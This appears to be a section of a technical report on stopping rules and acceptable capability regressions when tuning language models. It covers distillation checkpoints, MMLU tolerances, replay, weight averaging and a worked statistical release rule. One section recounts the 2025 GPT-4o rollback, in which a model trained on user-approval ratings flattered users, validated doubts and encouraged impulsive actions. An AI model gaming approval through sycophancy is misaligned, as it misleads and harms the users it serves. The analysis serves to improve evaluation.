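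| Stopping rule | Average step | Accuracy | Points below the run's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, step 40 | 40 | 33.13% | 0.10 |
| Fixed, step 100 | 100 | 27.92% | 5.31 |
| Fixed, step 260 | 260 | 29.75% | 3.48 |
| KL falls to 60% of its first value | 48.9 | 32.14% | 1.09 |
| KL falls to 40% of its first value | 66.7 | 30.13% | 3.11 |

Stopping at step 40 worked best, but nobody could have known that without seeing the results. Acikgoz and colleagues did not test any of the rules on new pairs of models. Even within these runs, the 60% threshold led to no loss with one teacher and a loss of 3.23 points with another.

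*Beyond the Teacher* (2026), another distillation study, calls two rules oracles: keeping the checkpoint with the highest evaluation score, and stopping just before the first dip in that score. Both use the evaluation results to choose the model, so those results are no longer a fair test of it.

### Checkpoints that need further training

If preference tuning comes before another stage, the developer has to choose the checkpoint that will do best after that stage. Acikgoz and colleagues started reinforcement learning from several distilled checkpoints. The checkpoint that started with the highest accuracy also finished highest, at 43.1%. Later checkpoints, which had already declined, finished between 38.5% and 40.8%, so reinforcement learning didn't fully repair the damage from stopping distillation too late.

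In Olmo 3, a model that scored lower was a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues limited answer length during DPO, which lowered scores on maths benchmarks. They accepted the loss because people who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter answers. After reinforcement learning, the length-limited model performed better, and its training was also more reliable.

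The student in the distillation runs scored lower because it had trained for too long, whereas Olmo 3 scored lower because it had learned to write less. A developer with the resources should try a short run of the next stage from each of two or three candidate checkpoints before choosing one.

### A tolerance of 2 to 5% on MMLU

Setting a limit for each skill requires choosing how much loss to tolerate. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives 2 to 5% as a tolerable regression on MMLU, without citing evidence for the range. It is also unclear whether the loss is relative or in percentage points, so for a model that scores 60, a 5% loss could mean three points or five.

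Measurement error doesn't justify such a wide range. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports an MMLU score of 64.3 for a small Gemma model, with an interval from 63.3 to 65.4. A single score is therefore accurate to within about one point, and comparing two checkpoints question by question can detect even smaller differences.

Safety tuning can cause losses of this size. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Averaged over three training seeds, the staged version scored lower on MMLU by 2.0 points for a Llama model, 0.9 for a Qwen model and 3.0 for a Yi model, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.6 points or less. However, its rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts was 13.6 points lower.

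That may be a good trade, but it shows only that losses of two or three points happen, not that users can tolerate them. The comparison is also between two tuned models, so it doesn't measure how much either lost relative to its baseline.

A five-point fall is larger than it sounds. By the correction for guessing that Harmon and colleagues use, a model that scores 60% on four-option questions knows about 47% of the answers. At 55%, it knows 40%, so it has lost a seventh of what it knew. Even a two-point fall could be serious if it is concentrated in one area. If it came entirely from subjects that make up a tenth of the questions, the score on those subjects would fall by 20 points.

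MMLU is also a poor guide to other skills. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen lost far more on school maths than on MMLU. *Wnuan* (2026), which describes models tuned to answer questions about a company's internal documents, reports that one model lost 5.3 points on MMLU, 5.0 on IFEval and 7.8 on C-Eval after supervised tuning. A developer who accepted the MMLU loss as only slightly outside the range would also have accepted the larger loss on C-Eval.

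There is therefore no good evidence that 2 to 5% is a safe limit. Developers can better set a limit by considering how a loss would affect users. If a product makes a million tool calls a day, each extra percentage point of failures means 10,000 more failed calls, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable. The limit for trivia can reasonably be looser.

### What developers disclose

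For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained every reinforcement learning model for a fixed 256,000 episodes. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. They also reported that the third version of their chat model had become worse at writing rhyming poems. They responded by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

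Later reports more often explain why developers accepted a loss than how large a loss they would have refused. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that when the model reasoned before answering, its scores on AIME'24, a maths competition, and LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell after the last two training stages. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on hard problems, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. This disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show what the team would do about a larger fall.

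Ettinger and colleagues tested different amounts of preference data for Olmo 3 and found that benchmark scores fell once the amount passed an optimum. They cite earlier theory that stopping early is important in preference tuning. Because they located the optimum by experiment, another team would have to repeat the tests on its own model.

*Limite 1B* (2026) explains why its developers kept the checkpoints from update 213 of one reinforcement learning run and update 179 of another. After those points, the model moved too far from the version that had written its training answers, and the reward collapsed. The developers continued both runs past the chosen checkpoints and published the full curves, so readers can see the collapse. A collapse in reward is obvious, but a skill can decline long before it happens.

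*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) is more informative about regressions because it gives scores for each stage. Supervised tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 20.5 points, and DPO recovered 10.2 of them. For the larger model, DPO raised the average by 2.3 points. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU, which rose by 15.9 points, largely because fewer answers hit the token limit. The other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points. The larger model would have passed a check on its average score, but a check that allowed each category to fall by at most two points would have flagged at least one for further testing.

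The same report describes a formatting regression. The benchmark's prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, but DPO had encouraged the model to write more. The model with the better average may therefore be worse for someone who needs short answers.

According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, most papers on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards don't specify how they chose a checkpoint. A reader then can't tell whether the published score comes from a fixed stopping point or from whichever of 50 checkpoints happened to score highest.

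### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This was a change in behaviour rather than the loss of a skill such as arithmetic, but the decision to release the model shows how a stopping rule can fail.

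The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the company tested the model offline on skills such as maths and coding, and on chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers who spent time talking to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly identified sycophancy.

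OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The test results were good, but the testers had doubts. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured some of the same things that the training rewarded. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just added a reward based on those ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would likely do well on the test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the time of the rollback, similarly says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

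The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company could recover quickly because it still had an earlier model to redeploy.

OpenAI now says that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measurement or testers' judgement, and even when A/B tests look good. Previously, the tests that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by malicious users. The company also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

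These grounds for blocking a launch are qualitative and leave a lot to judgement. But they address the mistake in April, when nobody had agreed how much weight to give the testers' doubts against a favourable number. A stopping rule for a tuning run can address the same problem by letting a tester hold a release until someone has investigated the concern.

### After a breach

When a skill declines past its limit, the developer usually starts by returning to the last checkpoint that was within every limit. Resuming training from there also requires the optimiser's saved state, which contains running averages of past gradients. Continuing with the same data and settings will probably cause the same loss again, so the developer has to change something, such as the learning rate, the preference pairs or the mix of training data.

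The most common remedy is replay, which mixes older data into training. InstructGPT's use of pretraining text was an early example. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes a smaller version. After RLHF, the model called itself an AI assistant instead of ChatGLM when asked who it was. Its developers added a small amount of next-token training on human-written answers to each step of reinforcement learning.

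Replay can help even when the share is small. For *Wnuan*, developers varied the share of general examples in the training data:

| Share of general examples | General benchmarks | Questions about the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.15 | 82.04 |
| 4.5% | 83.27 | 80.62 |
| 22.6% | 83.65 | 81.05 |

Raising the replay share from zero to 4.5% produced three-quarters of the improvement on general benchmarks. Scores on company questions were about one point lower with replay, but they didn't fall steadily as the share increased, so the difference may be noise. A separate validation set showed a drop of only 0.2 points.

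Replay requires choosing which old skills to keep training. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts the mix automatically, giving less weight to objectives that have stopped improving and more to those that are doing badly or changing erratically. In experiments on two Qwen vision-language models, the method preserved general capabilities and improved reasoning. Phan and colleagues prefer replay to a KL penalty alone because the penalty covers only the current task.

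Another option is to average the weights of the models from before and after tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 0$ gives the reference model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) found that this interpolation gave a better trade-off between reward and retained skills than the other methods it compared. Using a different $\alpha$ for different layers improved the trade-off further.

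Later evidence on averaging is mixed. Hu and colleagues' equal mixture of two models beat both on MMLU-Pro but scored 30 points below the chat model on following instructions, and Harmon and colleagues found that averaging did not reliably prevent forgetting. *Limite 1B* describes a repair after reinforcement learning that combined checkpoint averaging with two short rounds of supervised tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

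Averaging is still worth trying because it needs no further training. A developer can make mixtures with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and run the capability suite on each. Every mixture is a new model, so it has to pass the same tests as any other candidate, including whether people still prefer its answers.

If none of these remedies works, the developer can accept the regression, as the Qwen team did. It is better to record the size of the loss and the reason for accepting it than to raise the limit until the model passes.

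### A worked rule

Suppose a developer is monitoring ten skills and saves 20 checkpoints during a run. A pilot run suggests that about 10% of answers will flip on each test, and the developer decides that no skill may fall by more than two points. The rule uses a separate set of questions for each of its three steps:

1. At every checkpoint, test each skill on 500 questions and compare the results with the baseline's, question by question. Raise an alert if the drop is significant at the 5% level, which here means about 2.3 points. Also raise an alert for all ten skills if KL on a fixed set of prompts passes the level at which the pilot run first lost a skill.
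2. After an alert, test the affected skill on 2,000 reserve questions. Stop the run if the drop on these questions is more than two points.
3. Before release, test each candidate on 5,000 further questions per skill. Reject it if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for any loss is above two points.

The first step can use likelihood scoring where it matches the baseline's written answers, but the other two should use written answers.

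If tuning has changed nothing, the first step will raise about ten false alerts. The standard error on the reserve questions is 0.7 points, so an unchanged skill has about a 0.2% chance of appearing to lose more than two points. Across the ten alerts, the expected number of false stops in the whole run is about 0.02. Checking these alerts takes 20,000 answers, compared with 100,000 for the routine tests.

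If a skill's true loss is four points, there is an 88% chance of an alert at any one checkpoint, and the second step will almost certainly confirm the alert. If the true loss is exactly two points, the second step will stop the run only about half the time. The release test is therefore stricter and requires evidence that the loss is below the limit. A model that has lost nothing passes all ten tests about 98% of the time with 5,000 questions per skill, but only 28% of the time with 2,000.

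Some skills will have too few test questions to rule out a small loss. With 500 questions, an unchanged skill would pass a five-point limit about 97% of the time but would usually fail a two-point limit. The developer should then either write more questions or admit that the test can only rule out larger losses.

Several checkpoints may pass. If $Q(c)$ is how much people prefer the answers from checkpoint $c$, $U_s(c)$ is the upper end of the interval for its loss on skill $s$, and $m_s$ is the limit for that skill, the developer should choose the checkpoint that

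$$\text{maximises } Q(c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad U_s(c)\le m_s \text{ for every skill } s$$

This prevents a large gain in preference from offsetting an unacceptable loss of skill. The people who judge $Q$ should also be able to pause a release if something not covered by any of the ten tests seems wrong.

The limits also need to hold across releases. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using each accepted version as the reference for the next evaluation. If every release may lose up to two points relative to the last, five releases could lose ten points without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the developer can keep one older release as a second baseline and limit the total loss relative to it.
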